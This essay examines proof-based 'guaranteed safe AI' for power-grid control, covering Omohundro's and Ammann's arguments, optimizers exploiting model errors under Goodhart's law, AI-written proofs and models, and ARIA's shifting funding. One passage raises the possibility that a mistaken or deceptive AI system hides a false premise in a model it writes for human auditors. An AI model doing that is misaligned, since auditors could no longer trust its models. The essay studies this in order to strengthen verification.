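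Steve Omohundro, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, responds to critics that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find and exploit whatever flaws it has. Omohundro doesn't claim that proof makes safety easy. The argument is too strong for today's grids, which work nearly all the time without proofs. But most of the blackouts began with weather, trees or mistakes, and nobody was searching for the grid's weak points. Two transformers in California tripping at the wrong moment is a rare coincidence in ordinary operation, but an attacker could look for that combination. The record may therefore understate the need for proofs against capable adversaries.

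Omohundro also appeals to Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees a first-order proof only for statements that are true in every world consistent with the axioms. If a grid is safe only because the trees under its lines happen to be short, there is no proof of its safety until someone adds the height of the trees to the axioms.

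A proof could also do harm by making people less careful. WECC's planners relied on the conditions they had studied to rule out cascading, even though they had only simulations, and a certificate could make people more likely to reason the same way.

### When an optimizer exploits the model's errors

Human operators usually stay well inside their limits, partly from habit. A controller that minimizes cost has no such habit. For a given amount of power, the energy lost as heat in a line falls with the square of the voltage, so raising a line from 400 to 435 kilovolts cuts that loss by about 15%:

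1 − (400 / 435)² ≈ 0.15

Suppose a verified controller in Spain had been designed to minimize losses while keeping the voltage at or below 435 kilovolts. Minimizing losses would have favored running close to 435 all day. The transformer near Granada tripped when the grid was at only 417.9, because its protection was badly set. The controller would have tripped it on the first day, while an operator who kept the grid near 400 might never have discovered the bad setting.

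Searching through many plans makes this worse. Imagine that a model wrongly approves 1% of possible plans because it leaves out a real constraint. Those plans tend to look cheap, since they don't pay to satisfy it. If they always look cheapest, an optimizer that compares k randomly chosen plans picks a bad one whenever its list contains one:

| Plans compared | Chance of picking a bad one (1 − 0.99^k) |
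|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% |

The formula (1 − ε)^n requires a bound on the model's error rate under the controller that will run. Estimates from ordinary operation don't reliably provide that bound, because a better optimizer can raise the error rate even if the grid doesn't change.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar danger for specifications under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target. They also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. People may change how they behave around AI, as when human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

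Optimization also gives the best argument for Ammann's insistence on soundness. If a model is right 99% of the time, an optimizer can seek out the other 1%, whereas a sound model has no such errors to find, however hard the optimizer searches. But a single unsound premise may remove that protection, so the model has to meet a higher standard as optimizers get stronger.

### AI that writes proofs and models

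Finding proofs used to be a main obstacle to formal verification, but AI has made it much easier. Suppose an AI system proves a famous conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof might be millions of lines long.

Mathematicians could trust a machine-checked proof of a conjecture without reading every line, but they would have to trust the checker and confirm that the theorem proved is the conjecture. They can often state the conjecture in a sentence and may have agreed on that statement for decades. A theorem about a power grid has no such agreed statement, and its premises change whenever a power plant closes for maintenance. In a programme thesis for ARIA (May 2026), Ammann makes the general point that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

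The thesis also admits that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. It suggests using certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state x of the system a number V(x), a little like the height of a ball in a bowl. If f is the model's rule for the next state, the checker confirms that

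V(f(x)) < V(x)

for every state in some region except the resting point. With a few technical conditions, this shows that the system settles down instead of swinging out of control. AI can search for V, and a small trusted program can check it. But the check uses f, so it passes just as easily if the real grid follows a different rule.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but expects major help with modeling to come only with superintelligence, if at all. That looks too pessimistic for grids, because much of the knowledge missing from the models was already in writing. A draft study had described the trouble with IID's transformers eight months before the 2011 blackout. The inquiry into the 2011 freeze named the parts that froze again in 2021. An AI system could read every study, outage notice and inspection report, compare them with an operator's model, and list the contradictions.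 In his thesis, Ammann calls for tools of this kind, which would show human auditors hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

Other facts were not in any document. Nobody had measured the clearance under the lines near Cleveland that summer, so reading faster would not have produced the number, though AI could have pointed out that it was missing.

AI can also introduce errors when it writes models. When ChatGPT translated a model of the AWS outage into another language, it dropped the delays that caused the failure. Ammann wants people to audit the models rather than let AI write them unsupervised, since a mistaken or deceptive system could hide a false premise in one. Auditing limits how much AI can speed up the work, because people still have to read the assumptions.

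### Why ARIA stopped funding the grid test

ARIA's programme was supposed to provide direct evidence on this question. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for the first phase of its work on applications and planned a second phase of £8.4 million about a year later. The call invited proposals for several areas, including energy and telecommunication networks.

The plans changed in two steps. In November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained why ARIA had dropped an £18 million effort to train specialized AI for the programme. Dalrymple, then the director, expected that ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the needed abilities, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won the funding. ARIA moved the money to building general tools for modeling and proof.

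In 2026 ARIA also canceled the second phase for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. It let existing projects finish and considered extending a few. ARIA said that AI had advanced faster than it expected, disproving its hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available. It judged that cybersecurity needed guaranteed tools most urgently. Dalrymple had already argued that results come faster in information technology, and Ammann's thesis adds that international agreement on "gatekeeper" systems had become less likely.

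ARIA did not say that grids had proved too hard to model, so the cancellation is not evidence for Dickson's or Hatfield-Dodds's views, though it also means the programme won't soon produce evidence against them. The cancellation also moved the work to software, where proofs have the best record because the system's rules can be read. The thesis still lists energy and telecommunications as later targets.

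The completed grid work is useful but doesn't test the guarantee. PSAL Oxford, which ran the SAGEflex project, had planned to extend its platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow. PSAL Oxford lists two key outputs:

- a method for coordinating large numbers of household devices
- a demonstration that AI data centers could help steady a grid's frequency by capping the power their processors use

*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) gives each device its own neural network, and each device acts only on what it can measure locally, without communicating with the others. During training, the method uses a model of the local network's physics to teach the devices to respect that network's limits. Such training can make violations rare in the simulated conditions, but a proof would have to cover conditions that the simulation never produced.

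Another of ARIA's projects also laid groundwork for a guarantee. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses.

Marchesini et al. (2026), in *MARL2Grid-TR*, tested current methods for teams of learning agents on realistic grid operations, with partial information and hard physical constraints. They found that the methods struggled even though no proofs were required.

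### What each side should expect to see

Dickson expects formal methods to yield, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of physical systems over short periods. Today's largest certified grid controller, whose guarantee covers 2.5 seconds and a 2% rise in demand, fits that prediction. Supporters should expect both figures to grow quickly now that AI can search for certificates. A convincing result would be a certified controller that runs part of a real network for a year, through at least one severe storm, with limits tight enough for an operator to use. Hatfield-Dodds has said a demonstration project would be welcome, even if it meant losing a bet.

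ARIA's cybersecurity work should produce evidence sooner, since the programme ends in late 2027. Teams will build security software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions, and ARIA will pay a separate team to attack it. Both sides should expect very few attacks to reveal an error in a proof. But the critics should expect attackers to succeed often by exploiting something nobody thought to state, while Ammann and Omohundro should expect successful attacks to be rare and mostly to break an assumption already stated.

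The claim that AI can find false assumptions has to be tested on future failures, because current models were probably trained on the inquiries into past ones. Before next winter, a grid operator could have an AI system audit its planning model and publish a dated list of doubtful assumptions. After the next major failure, investigators could check whether the assumption that failed was on the list. They could also count how many of the others were true, since a list of 10,000 doubtful assumptions would be little better than none, even if it included the one that failed.

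If optimization selects actions that depend on a model's errors, automated controllers should encounter unmodeled conditions more often than human operators do on the same network, especially when the controllers operate it closer to its limits. Operators could measure this by having a controller recommend actions without carrying them out, then having engineers inspect the equipment each recommendation relies on.
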